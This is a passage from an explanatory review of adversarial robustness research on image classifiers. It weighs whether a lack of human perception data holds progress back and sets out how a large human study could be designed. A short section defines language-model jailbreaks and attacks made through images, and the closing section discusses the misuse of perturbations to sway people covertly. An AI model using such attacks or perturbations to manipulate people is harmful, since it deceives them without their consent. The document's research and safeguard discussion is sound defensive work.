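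A more direct option is to train networks on people's answers to ambiguous images. Wei and colleagues did this with handwritten digits. Before this training, one network's uncertainty about an image barely predicted how much people disagreed about it, with a rank correlation of 0.08. Afterwards, the correlation was 0.74. The test images were new but came from the same process as the training images, so the result doesn't show that the network would match people on images changed in other ways. Getting this result also took more than 100,000 human answers, with only ten digits to classify.

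## Whether measuring people is what holds robustness research back

Adversarial benchmarks don't directly measure progress toward a classifier whose answer changes only when a person's would. They treat the clean photograph's label as correct for every image within the perturbation budget and count any other answer as an error, without testing how people would label the altered images.

If nobody knows at what point people would stop calling a picture a horse, developers can't tell which answers their networks should give near that point, or what score a network with human perception would get. Mineault and colleagues, citing Bartoldson and colleagues, call this gap a bottleneck. The gap is real, but it holds research back only if closing it would speed up progress more than, say, better training methods would.

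### A predicted ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know why nobody had solved adversarial robustness even on CIFAR-10, where standard networks classify clean images almost perfectly. To find out how far scale alone could go, they adversarially trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic images. They then fitted a formula to the loss on attacked test images:

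$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, and E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. For a hypothetical generator whose images match real ones perfectly, the fit gave α = 0.24, β = 0.23 and E = 0.48. Accuracy under attack was close to 1.26 − 0.75L, so the predicted maximum accuracy, reached when L = E, is about 90%.

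Networks would need far more computation to approach that ceiling. Halving the remaining excess loss takes about 370 times as much computation, with the best split between parameters and images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

The ceiling is extrapolated far beyond the experiments, because their most robust network took only about 10²¹ operations to train. A second formula, fitted to a wider set of the same experiments, gives E = 0.52, which lowers the ceiling to about 87%. For one of the real image generators they used, the first formula gives a ceiling of about 84%.

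The formulas also assume that the training method stays the same. The team used the formulas to find better combinations of network size and training data. A network with 79 million parameters beat the previous record holder, which had 267 million, with the same training compute. Their largest network raised the record accuracy under AutoAttack from about 71% to 73.71%. They conclude that meaningful progress will require more efficient training algorithms and better architectures, so the scaling results alone do not suggest that a lack of human data is holding robustness research back.

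### Three observers and 2,629 images

The link to human perception comes from a small study in the same paper. The team attacked the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and kept the 2,629 that their record network misclassified. Three members of the team chose one of the ten categories for each attacked image and rated their confidence as low or higher. They worked at their own pace and later labelled the clean versions. GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, was the fourth observer.

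The three people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly on average, and GPT-4 labelled 44%. Bartoldson and colleagues then assumed that people would label all the other 7,371 images correctly, which gives an estimated human accuracy of 90.46% on the full test set.

This is very close to the predicted ceiling for networks, but the match may be partly coincidence. If people missed 5% of the other images, the estimate would fall to about 87%. Some of the errors were also unrelated to the attack. The paper reports that average performance was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean versions. If this means percentage points, people also missed about 11% of the clean versions, which would account for nearly a third of their error rate on the attacked images.

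The estimate doesn't measure how people would do under a direct attack either, as Bartoldson and colleagues note. It also depends on the network attacked, since an attack on a more robust network would probably have to make changes that people notice more.

The more useful result is that the team found 727 images, about 7% of the test set, that no longer fit their labels. It counted an image as valid if at least two of the four observers labelled it correctly, or if one did so with higher confidence, and otherwise as invalid. For 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. Many of the rest showed no clear object. Without the invalid images, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

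The same count is also the best evidence against the bottleneck claim. The other 1,902 images, 72% of the network's errors, were still recognisable by the team's rule, so we can tell that the network got them wrong without measuring human perception in more detail.

### When stability is the wrong answer

A network is too sensitive if it changes its answer when a person would not, and too invariant if it keeps its answer when a person would change theirs. Standard benchmarks penalise excess sensitivity but can reward excess invariance. Tramèr and colleagues showed that there can be a trade-off between the two. If a fixed limit on image changes is large enough to alter what people see, making a network stable to every change within that limit makes it too invariant.

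Consider a network that always chooses the category most people would choose. With r(x) measured in the benchmark's norm, its score at a budget of ε would be

$$S_{\text{human}}(\epsilon) = \Pr\big[c(x) = y \;\text{ and }\; r(x) > \epsilon\big]$$

Whenever the human boundary lay within the attack budget, an attacker with full access to this network could push an image just across it, and the benchmark would count the network's new answer as an error. Another network could resist more of these attacks only by keeping the original label on images that people now see differently. Above a certain score, further gains would therefore indicate less agreement with people.

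The 727 invalid images suggest that this ideal network would score at most about 93% on CIFAR-10. It could score much lower, because an attack on another network will probably miss many of the nearest human decision boundaries.

The distance r(x) also differs between images, so no single budget suits all of them. A budget of 8/255 may be enough to make one blurry horse look like a dog, while another horse would stay recognisable at several times that budget. If a benchmark's designers reduce the budget to suit the first image, they no longer test whether networks are stable enough on the second.

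Adversarial training can wrongly teach networks to ignore changes that people can see, because attacked images keep their original labels. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image from a training-style attack that is still labeled "horse" but looks like a dog or something between the two. They suggest removing such images from the training data but did not measure how much that would help.

### A network that keeps its answer too long

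A July 2026 study tests invariance at much larger perturbations. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, reverses the usual attack by looking for an image x′ that satisfies

$$\|x' - x\|_2 \ge \epsilon_l \quad\text{and}\quad f(x') = y$$

The search follows the gradient that makes the correct label more likely, while moving the image at least a distance ε_l from the original. It produces a heavily altered image that the network still labels correctly with almost complete confidence.

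Borji showed such images from CIFAR-10 to five people, who could answer "cannot tell". For comparison, they also saw images with random noise of the same ℓ2 size.

| ℓ2 size of the change | Network | People | People, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 85% | 85% |
| 2.5 | 100% | 88% | 81% |
| 5 | 100% | 63% | 50% |
| 8 | 100% | 37% | 44% |
| 12 | 100% | 9% | 8% |
| 16 | 100% | 8% | 5% |

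The pilot produced only 260 judgements, and the 8% figure is based on 12 of them. The general decline is clear, but the differences between the two human columns could easily be due to chance.

Adversarial training did not help. A network with 45% accuracy under ordinary attack kept its original label on every image at the largest perturbations. Across the defences Borji tested, resistance to small perturbations was essentially uncorrelated with resistance to these large ones. An ordinary robustness score is therefore a poor predictor of how long a network will keep a label after the object has disappeared.

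This is weaker evidence about standard benchmarks. The usual CIFAR-10 budget allows an ℓ2 change of at most 1.7, and people were still doing well at 2.5. At the two largest sizes, they chose "cannot tell" on about 80% of trials, so they usually did not see a different object. The network could not answer "cannot tell", and if people had also been forced to guess among the ten categories, their accuracy would have risen from 8% to about 16%.

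### Where the records stand

RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust classifiers, tests networks with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 robust networks on it in July 2026 with the best standard networks. CIFAR-100 images are the same size as CIFAR-10 images but are divided into 100 categories.

| Benchmark and budget | Record under attack | Record holder's clean accuracy | Best standard network's clean accuracy |
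|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

The first record is about 15 percentage points below the human estimate for the same benchmark. ImageNet has no comparable human estimate, but attacks on it may change a photograph by at most 6.1 in ℓ2 norm, and none of the experiments described so far changed most people's answers with a perturbation that small. The original labels are therefore probably still right for most attacked ImageNet photographs, which would put the human ceiling well above 62%.

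The leaderboard does not include every robust network. Adversarial training on web-scale data has produced an ImageNet result 11.4 percentage points above the previous record. The newest network in Bunzel's snapshot dates from 2024, so the leaderboard had not advanced for well over a year. A shortage of human data could explain the pause, but so could the cost of adversarial training or a loss of interest in these benchmarks.

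All four records come from Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, who improved existing robust networks without retraining them. Before each activation function, they replace an internal signal a with its average μ if the two are close:

$$a' = \begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a-\mu| \le k\sigma\\ a & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here σ is the signal's standard deviation over the training images, and k sets the width of the band. Small variations around the average carry little information about the category, but an attacker can combine many of them. Blocking these variations raised the four records by 1.6 to 2.6 percentage points with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

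On CIFAR-10, Amini and colleagues improved the record network that Bartoldson and colleagues had trained. Neither the original training nor the improvement used human answers to perturbed images. However, Amini and colleagues' method blocks some signals, and blocked signals have a gradient of zero, which can make gradient-based attacks less effective. Part of the improvement may therefore come from making the network's weaknesses harder to find.

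### A biological idea that failed a harder test

A defence by Fort and Lakshminarayanan shows how large that problem can be. Loosely inspired by the way the eyes keep moving over a scene, they give a network copies of each image at several resolutions, with random noise added. They also combine predictions from several of its layers, using a rule meant to stop any one layer from dominating. They reported high robustness even without adversarial training, and their attacks produced changes that looked to people like the target category.

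In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with the published code and attacked 100 test images with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Each row of the table extends the attack in the row above.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
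| Design the attack with a simple average in place of the combining rule | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Average the gradients over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The combining rule and the random noise had prevented the attacks from using informative gradients, so the network seemed much more robust than it was. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also reported better results from larger networks that combined the method with adversarial training, but they had not released those networks, so Zhang and colleagues could not test them.

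The defence shows that perturbations that make sense to people do not guarantee robustness. This matters for the bottleneck claim because a developer who relied on people's impressions of these images would have been badly misled. The defence does not show that multi-scale processing can replace human data.

Attacks can have bugs too. An earlier version of the re-test allowed perturbations far larger than the stated budget. Fort found the bug, and the figures above come from the corrected version.

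### Training on a child's view of the world

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, trained networks on images that began blurred, faint and almost colourless and became clearer during training. They based the schedule on decades of measurements of how sharpness, contrast sensitivity and colour vision develop in people from birth to age 25.

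This raised a ResNet-50's accuracy under projected gradient descent from 11% to 39% at the strongest attack setting tested. Contrast sensitivity contributed the most. The filters apply only during training, so the finished network is an ordinary ResNet-50 with no added noise or unusual operations that could hide its gradients. That makes the gain more believable than the original claims for the multi-scale defence. But the gain was measured against only one type of attack and can't be compared directly with the AutoAttack records.

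Lu and colleagues also compared their method with adversarial training, which took 4.6 times as much computation. The adversarially trained networks did well against gradient-based attacks, but the developmental networks did better against random disturbances such as impulse noise, and under many ordinary kinds of image degradation. So their advantage was mostly in a kind of robustness that adversarial benchmarks don't measure.

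The team needed no new measurements of how people respond to adversarial perturbations, so the result still counts against the narrow claim that a lack of such measurements holds robustness research back. But it fits the broader idea that psychophysics can improve networks, because the training schedule came from existing psychophysics.

### Attacks on language models

Even knowing exactly how people categorise photographs might do little to make language models, which many AI safety researchers worry about, more robust to jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. The developers' policy determines whether the model should refuse, and the attacker doesn't need to keep the prompt similar to a harmless original.

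Attackers can also attack models through images, but the harm still comes from what the model does. If an altered photograph makes a model give dangerous instructions, the attack has worked whether or not people notice the alteration. Human perception matters more when the model's task is to report what a picture shows.

Bartoldson and colleagues argue that if adversarial training takes this much compute for tiny photographs in ten categories, making much larger systems robust may be impractical. Measuring the human boundary would not remove that concern, because it is about compute and training methods.

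### Target, evaluation and training data

A lack of human measurements could hold research back by leaving the target unclear, making progress hard to evaluate, or depriving networks of useful training data. The evidence is strongest for the effect on evaluation, and it supports a narrower claim than the roadmap's.

The correct label is unclear for some adversarial images. This seems to be true of at least 7% of the CIFAR-10 test set at the standard perturbation budget, and it will matter more as robust accuracy approaches 90%. At present, most of the known errors are on images that people can still label. Robust accuracy has also risen without better knowledge of the correct labels, from the 46% that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017 to about 75%, though the two figures were measured with different attacks.

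For evaluation, human answers can reveal excess invariance that stronger attacks on a network can't. If a network keeps answering "horse" as a picture is altered, only human judgement can show whether the picture still contains a horse. Human data could therefore show whether a network set a new robustness record by classifying images more as people do or by ignoring more of what people see.

But weak attacks have caused much larger errors in evaluation than invalid images have, and human answers can't correct a score inflated by a weak attack. Removing the invalid images changed the record network's score by about 6 percentage points, whereas the stronger attack on the multi-scale defence changed its CIFAR-10 score by about 50 points. Even a routine choice of attack can matter as much as the invalid images did. In tests by Reznik and colleagues, one robust ImageNet network scored 48.4% under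 projected gradient descent with 100 steps and 42.4% under AutoAttack.

The case for using human answers as training data is the weakest. In Mineault and colleagues' simulations, the robust teacher was another network rather than a person. Tuning networks on people's answers to ambiguous digits helped them predict those answers, but this doesn't show that the networks became better at resisting attacks.

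Robust training also uses too many images for people to judge them all. The record network from Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 500 million images, with a new attack on each one, which is about 4,300 times the number of human answers in the digit experiment. Human answers could at most correct the labels of a small, carefully chosen set, or train a model of human judgement to label the rest, though an attacker could then look for weaknesses in that model too.

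## What a large-scale human study would have to establish

Mineault and colleagues propose large-scale online psychophysics in a single line and don't say what the study should measure. The disagreements about human robustness suggest five quantities to measure. In the table, t(x,u) is again the distance from photograph x along direction u at which people's majority answer changes, and r(x) is the shortest such distance in any direction.

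| Quantity | Measurement | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of r(x) across photographs | The smallest change that works on each of several hundred photographs | Whether clear photographs usually lie far from a boundary |
| Variation of t(x,u) across directions | Distances along directions from several guide models, random noise and pasted objects | Whether guide models find weak points or just draw a new object efficiently |
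| Agreement between observers | Repeated answers from the same people to the same images | Whether a perturbation that works on one person works on others |
| Effect of viewing conditions | The same images at several viewing times and sizes | Whether a boundary depends on one experimental set-up |
| Effect of the task | The same images with two options, nine options and free description | Whether people see a different object or only press a different button |

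The photographs should be a random sample. If 1% of all photographs had a boundary that the search could find within a given budget, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. So if the search failed on all 300, it would probably succeed on fewer than 1% of all photographs. The study would still miss boundaries that the search can't find.

Gaziv and colleagues also ask how often robust networks indicate nearby boundaries that people don't have. To answer this, experimenters would have to fix the list of perturbations before collecting any responses and then report every failure.

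### How many answers the measurements need

A full matrix of people's sensitivity to small changes around one 224 × 224 colour photograph has D = 150,528 rows and columns. It is symmetric, so the number of separate entries is

$$\frac{D(D+1)}{2} \approx 11.3 \text{ billion}$$

Participants in the experiment by Reznik and colleagues each gave 168 usable answers in about 20 minutes and were paid $12 an hour, or about 2.4 cents per answer. One answer per matrix entry would be far too few, and even that would cost about $270 million for a single photograph. Experimenters therefore have to use models to choose a few directions, as the eigen-distortion method does, or restrict the images to a family with few dimensions. With 20 directions, the matrix has only 210 entries.

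The number of answers needed along each direction depends on the size of the effect. Let p₀ be the rate at which answers follow the perturbation if it has no effect, and p₁ the true rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, an experimenter needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2$$

independent answers. The table gives the results for a chance level of 50%. The last two rows come from exact calculations, because the formula is less accurate for small numbers.

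| True rate | Independent answers needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 75% | 30 |
| 90% | 12 |

Veerabadran and colleagues found a 52% preference at their smallest perturbation budget. They could detect this effect because they averaged over many images. Their 389 participants each judged 96 informative pairs, giving about 9,300 answers per budget if the four budgets had equal shares. Showing the same effect for one particular pair of images would have required about 4,900 different people, and doing so for a thousand pairs would cost about $117,000. But if 90% of people abandon the original category, 12 people per image are enough to show that the majority has changed, and a thousand images would cost less than $300.

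These figures assume that the answers are independent, but answers from one person tend to resemble each other. If each person gives m answers with a correlation of ρ between them, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 96 answers per person and a correlation of only 0.01, the required number rises from 4,900 to about 9,600. Answers to the same image are also correlated. Reznik and colleagues accounted for both correlations by repeatedly resampling participants and images to calculate their margins of error.

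Locating a boundary takes more answers than showing that the majority answer has changed. A recent colour-vision experiment used 240 answers for each directly measured threshold. At that rate, testing ten directions for each of a thousand photographs would require 2.4 million answers and about $57,000 in participant pay, before platform fees and discarded data. One person could not give all 240 answers for a photograph, because people remember what they have seen, but many people could each give a few, which would produce a boundary for the group. The study is therefore affordable if the experimenters can choose the right ten directions.

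### Choosing which images people see

The simplest design is a fixed set of images prepared in advance. Everyone judges the same images, and other researchers can later compare new models with the same answers. The collection reanalysed by Caglar and colleagues uses this design and includes twelve kinds of distortion, each at several strengths. Gaziv and colleagues also used it, with perturbations at 14 budgets.

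A fixed set misses every boundary that lies off the chosen directions, and small differences between guide models can change which directions are chosen. Gaziv and colleagues found that guides trained with an ℓ∞ budget were much less effective at moving people towards a chosen category than guides trained with an ℓ2 budget. Using several kinds of guide and keeping the smallest successful change for each photograph would reduce this problem. The experimenter could also track how much each additional guide lowers that minimum. If the tenth guide doesn't lower it, more guides of the same kinds probably won't either, though they may all miss the same smaller changes.

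Adaptive procedures choose each image based on earlier answers. The next perturbation is stronger if the person still sees a dog and weaker if they see a bird. Most trials then fall near the threshold, where answers are most informative. However, adaptive procedures converge slowly when stimuli vary in many ways at once, according to *NEST* (2024), which proposes a neural-network method for such experiments.

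Newer methods look for a region of images. They assume the probability of a given answer to image x is Φ(f(x)), where f is an unknown smooth function, and search for the images where f crosses a chosen level. *Mixed Likelihood Variational Gaussian Processes* (2025) describes using this approach to find the stimuli that a person can't tell apart from a reference. For a category boundary, f would be the evidence for the new category over the old one, and the level would be zero. *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation* (2022) reports that in high dimensions, the search works well only if it selects each stimulus by predicting how much the answer would improve the estimate of the whole region.

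Even a perfect adaptive search can't leave the family of images it starts with. Suppose that the nearest boundary is flat and 5 units away, and that the experimenter searches all combinations of 100 random directions. The nearest point of the boundary within that family is typically

$$5 \times \sqrt{150{,}528/100} \approx 194$$

units away. The procedure would settle on that value, perhaps with a very small margin of error, and greatly overestimate r(x).

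A closed-loop search also updates the directions. In principle, it could do this without a guide model. The experimenter adds a random pattern to one copy of a photograph, subtracts it from another, and asks which copy looks more like a bird. Averaging the patterns, with their signs set by the answers, gradually reveals the direction that most increases the evidence for a bird. After N answers, the angle θ between the estimated and true directions is given approximately by

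$$\cos^2\theta = \frac{N}{N + D/c^2}$$

where c measures how strongly a typical random pattern sways the answer. Even if such patterns swayed people by 2 percentage points on average, as much as the network-designed perturbations did at the smallest budget, c would be only about 0.05. Getting within 45° of the true direction would then take about 60 million answers for one photograph. In a family with 100 dimensions and equally strong effects, it would take about 40,000.

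*Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) presents an evolutionary search that can use people's preferences to select among candidate images, but its target is still a network.

A study needs fewer human judgments if it uses people's answers to tune a model and then searches for images mostly with that model. Wei and colleagues did this to design images of digits that two particular people would read differently. In the first round, 18 people judged 500 images each. In the second, each person judged about 360 images designed with networks tuned to the first-round answers. The two people split between the intended digits about 3 percentage points more often than in the first round. When they did split, each person gave the digit intended for them about 12 points more often.

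The loop therefore worked, but one round of updating made only a modest difference. The loop could also settle on the first route it finds to another category, because it only collects answers about images near that route. Restarting from different guides would help show whether a shorter route exists.

The remaining option is to interpolate thresholds that nobody has measured. Hong, Bouhassira and colleagues (2026) did this for a two-dimensional plane of colours in *Comprehensive characterization of human color discrimination thresholds*. Eight people each saw three objects at a time, two of them the same colour, and picked the odd one out. Each trial involves two colours with two coordinates each, so a complete map of performance has four dimensions. The team spread the first 900 trials evenly over this space and chose the next 5,100 adaptively. They then fitted a model in which the noise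 in a person's perception changes smoothly across colours.

To check the map, the team measured 25 thresholds directly, using another 6,000 trials per person that were kept out of the fit. For every participant, the margins of error of the predicted and measured thresholds overlapped for at least 22 of the 25. Simulations and preliminary data suggest that the method will also work for colours that vary in three dimensions.

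Photographs are a much harder case because the number of trials needed to cover a space grows exponentially with its dimensions. The method avoids this only by assuming smoothness. If people change category along a narrow route, a smooth model with no trials on that route will miss the change. Hong and colleagues also found that their model overestimated the lowest thresholds and underestimated the highest. This bias was small for colours, but a similar one in a map of category boundaries would make the nearest boundaries seem farther away than they are. Some of the direct checks should therefore test the directions in which the model or a guide predicts the nearest boundaries.

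### Online participants and their screens

Online studies can collect millions of answers cheaply, but the experimenter can't see who is answering. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), a framework for testing whether people notice that images have been altered, lists ten hazards, including inattention, automated accounts, participants who talk to each other, and people who misrepresent themselves to qualify. Its protocol screens people without advertising the entry requirements, then tests their colour vision with five images and checks that they understand the task.

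The proportion of participants excluded for failing check trials varies widely. Wei and colleagues excluded 154 of their 400 online participants (39%). Reznik and colleagues excluded 6%. They had tuned their exclusion rule in a pilot and then applied it unchanged, which prevented them from adjusting it to favour a result.

Catch trials, which have an obvious answer, can also exclude careful participants. In most of their paired-comparison experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues ended the session if a participant got any of the eight catch trials wrong. Someone who makes a mistake on 2% of trials would fail 15% of the time. If the rule allowed one error, as in their Experiment 4, the same person would fail about 1% of the time. Catch trials should use clean images, because excluding people for unusual answers to perturbed ones would make observers look more alike than they are.

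Repeated trials can show how far observers really differ. Suppose that there are two options, that people give the same answer to a repeated image with probability a_same, and that two different people agree with probability a_different. Then

$$a_{\text{same}} - a_{\text{different}} = 2\,\operatorname{Var}(p_i)$$

where pᵢ is person i's probability of choosing the first option. In the experiment by Reznik and colleagues, two people agreed 81.3% of the time. If people had repeated their own answers 90% of the time, the standard deviation of pᵢ would be about 21 percentage points, which would mean substantial stable differences. If they had repeated them only 81.3% of the time, all the disagreement could be noise. Each participant did judge 30 images twice, but the team used those answers to check consistency. A study of individual boundaries would need more repeats, spaced far enough apart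 that people don't simply remember their first answer.

The same comparison affects the noise ceiling. If disagreement is mostly noise, no model can do much better than the group's majority answer, but if it comes from stable differences between people, a model tuned to each person could exceed that ceiling.

Screens add another source of variation. Hong and colleagues measured the light from their laboratory display, which is impossible for thousands of home computers. A change of 2 steps out of 255 may disappear on a dim screen, and a browser that resizes the image will alter the pattern. Viewing distance also changes the pattern's size on the retina. Images covered about 6 degrees of the visual field in the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues and 14.2 degrees in the original brief-flash experiment, so the same pattern would be more than twice as coarse in the latter.

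Veerabadran and colleagues dealt with this by designing perturbations that still worked on networks after random rotations of up to 30 degrees, shrinking to half size, and shifts of up to a quarter of the image's width. This makes an effect less likely to vanish on an unusual set-up. However, a perturbation that survives all these changes probably has to be larger, so the measured distance to the boundary may be too large. Retesting some images in a laboratory, on a calibrated screen at a fixed viewing distance, would show how much the online thresholds depend on equipment.

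Dujmović and colleagues found that people's agreement with networks depends heavily on the labels offered. The study should check for this effect separately by having some participants describe the images freely instead of pressing one of nine buttons.

### Testing whether the data helps

A large, accurate dataset of human answers could still be useless for building robust networks. To test this, researchers could train two networks with the same design and amount of computation, one with strong adversarial training alone and the other with the human answers added. They would then attack both with methods, norms and budgets not used in training, including an attack tailored to each network. If an attack changed what most people saw in an image, the new human label would count as correct.

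The study should train a third network with the same human answers shuffled between images. Networks trained with brain recordings became somewhat more robust even when the recordings were shuffled, so an improvement over adversarial training alone would not show that the content of the answers mattered.

The gain from human data also has to justify the cost of collecting it. If doubling the computation would also gain one percentage point, the better choice depends on the size of the network. Doubling the computation for a small network may cost less than collecting a million human answers, but for the largest networks the human data could be cheaper.

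A useful dataset should also help a network predict how new people will respond to new images. Some of those images must be found by searching for the network's own errors, as with controversial stimuli, because the four robust networks that Reznik and colleagues tested did much better on images designed against other networks than on images designed against themselves.

Confidence ratings make the test more sensitive. Reznik and colleagues also calculated a score from −1 to 1 that gives more weight to confident answers. On images designed against them, the two convolutional networks scored 0.10 and 0.15, which is weak but above chance, even though their choices alone had matched people's no more often than a coin toss would. A study that records only choices could miss such an early improvement.

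Several results would count against the bottleneck claim:

- The network with human answers is no more robust than the one with adversarial training alone, or no more robust than the one with shuffled answers.
- The network predicts people better but resists attacks no better. The data would then be valuable for studying vision, but a lack of it would not be what holds robustness back.
- Strong searches with many guides almost never change people's majority answer within the benchmark's budget. The original labels would then be right for nearly every attacked image, and human answers could add little to training or scoring at that budget.

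The researchers would have to decide in advance on the smallest gain worth having and then show that the true gain is probably below it. A statistically insignificant difference would not be enough to show this, because a small or noisy experiment can miss a real gain. Fazlija and colleagues apply the same reasoning to visibility, calling an attack imperceptible only if people's average ratings of altered and real images differ by less than a set tolerance.

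### The risk of covert influence

Data about which image changes sway people could help someone influence them without their knowledge. Gaziv and colleagues warn that their findings may make it easier for malicious actors to disrupt people's perception subtly and without consent. Veerabadran and colleagues note that even a weak effect on each person could be reliable across a population, and that software can produce the perturbations automatically. Their results suggest that an attacker might make a photograph of a politician look slightly more like a cat, but they don't know whether an attacker could make the politician look more trustworthy.

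*Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, a talk by a member of that team (Sohl-Dickstein, 2023), describes targeted manipulation of people by AI as one of the speaker's largest personal fears for the medium term. Sohl-Dickstein showed the audience two altered copies of a picture and asked which looked more like a cat. By Sohl-Dickstein's estimate, about 50% more hands went up for the copy perturbed towards "cat", a split of about 60 to 40. This effect is much larger than the one in the controlled experiment, but the demonstration used a single pair of images and people could see each other's hands.

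The measured effects are far too small to control decisions. A shift from 50% to 52% among a million evenly undecided people would change 20,000 choices. But in the signal model used earlier for brief flashes, a perturbation of the same strength would change a 99% preference by only about 0.1 percentage points. The perturbation would also have to affect something relevant to the choice, and a slightly stronger resemblance to a cat is rarely relevant. The much stronger perturbations from robust networks visibly change the picture, which makes them harder to use covertly.

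Two kinds of research would make the risk more immediate. One extends the method from objects to emotions and social impressions. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025) asked 66 people what emotions they saw in 1,678 generated faces and collected 22,450 answers. The faces were designed to have ambiguous expressions, so the study doesn't show that a slight change to a clear photograph would alter someone's impression of it. The other kind tunes models to individuals. Wei and colleagues needed only 500 answers per person to get a small effect. They write that their work "opened the door for personalized manipulation", which they present as a benefit for research.

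The researchers propose general safeguards. Gaziv and colleagues call for defences against such manipulation and for using the knowledge in ways people consent to, such as faster visual learning. Veerabadran and colleagues call for continued research on AI safety and security.

As more specific precautions, a large study could show only animals and everyday objects, since studying the disputes about category boundaries doesn't require faces or political images. It could also publish answers without information that links them to individual participants, and withhold models tuned to individuals. The hardest decision would be whether to release a network that accurately predicts the average person's answers. Developers could use it to label millions of training images, but its gradients would also guide a manipulator better than those of any robust network now available.

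Websites could partly protect people from adversarial images. Fazlija and colleagues note that processing images before a network sees them can often smooth out small perturbations, and a website could do the same before showing images to people. But perturbations built to survive rotation and resizing may survive this too. Automatic screening may catch larger changes. When 346 people judged images from six attacks that alter colours or regenerate parts of a picture, none of the attacks produced images that passed as unaltered, and GPT-4o consistently flagged the images from four of them. Those attacks were designed to fool networks, so a screening tool would still need testing on perturbations designed to sway people.
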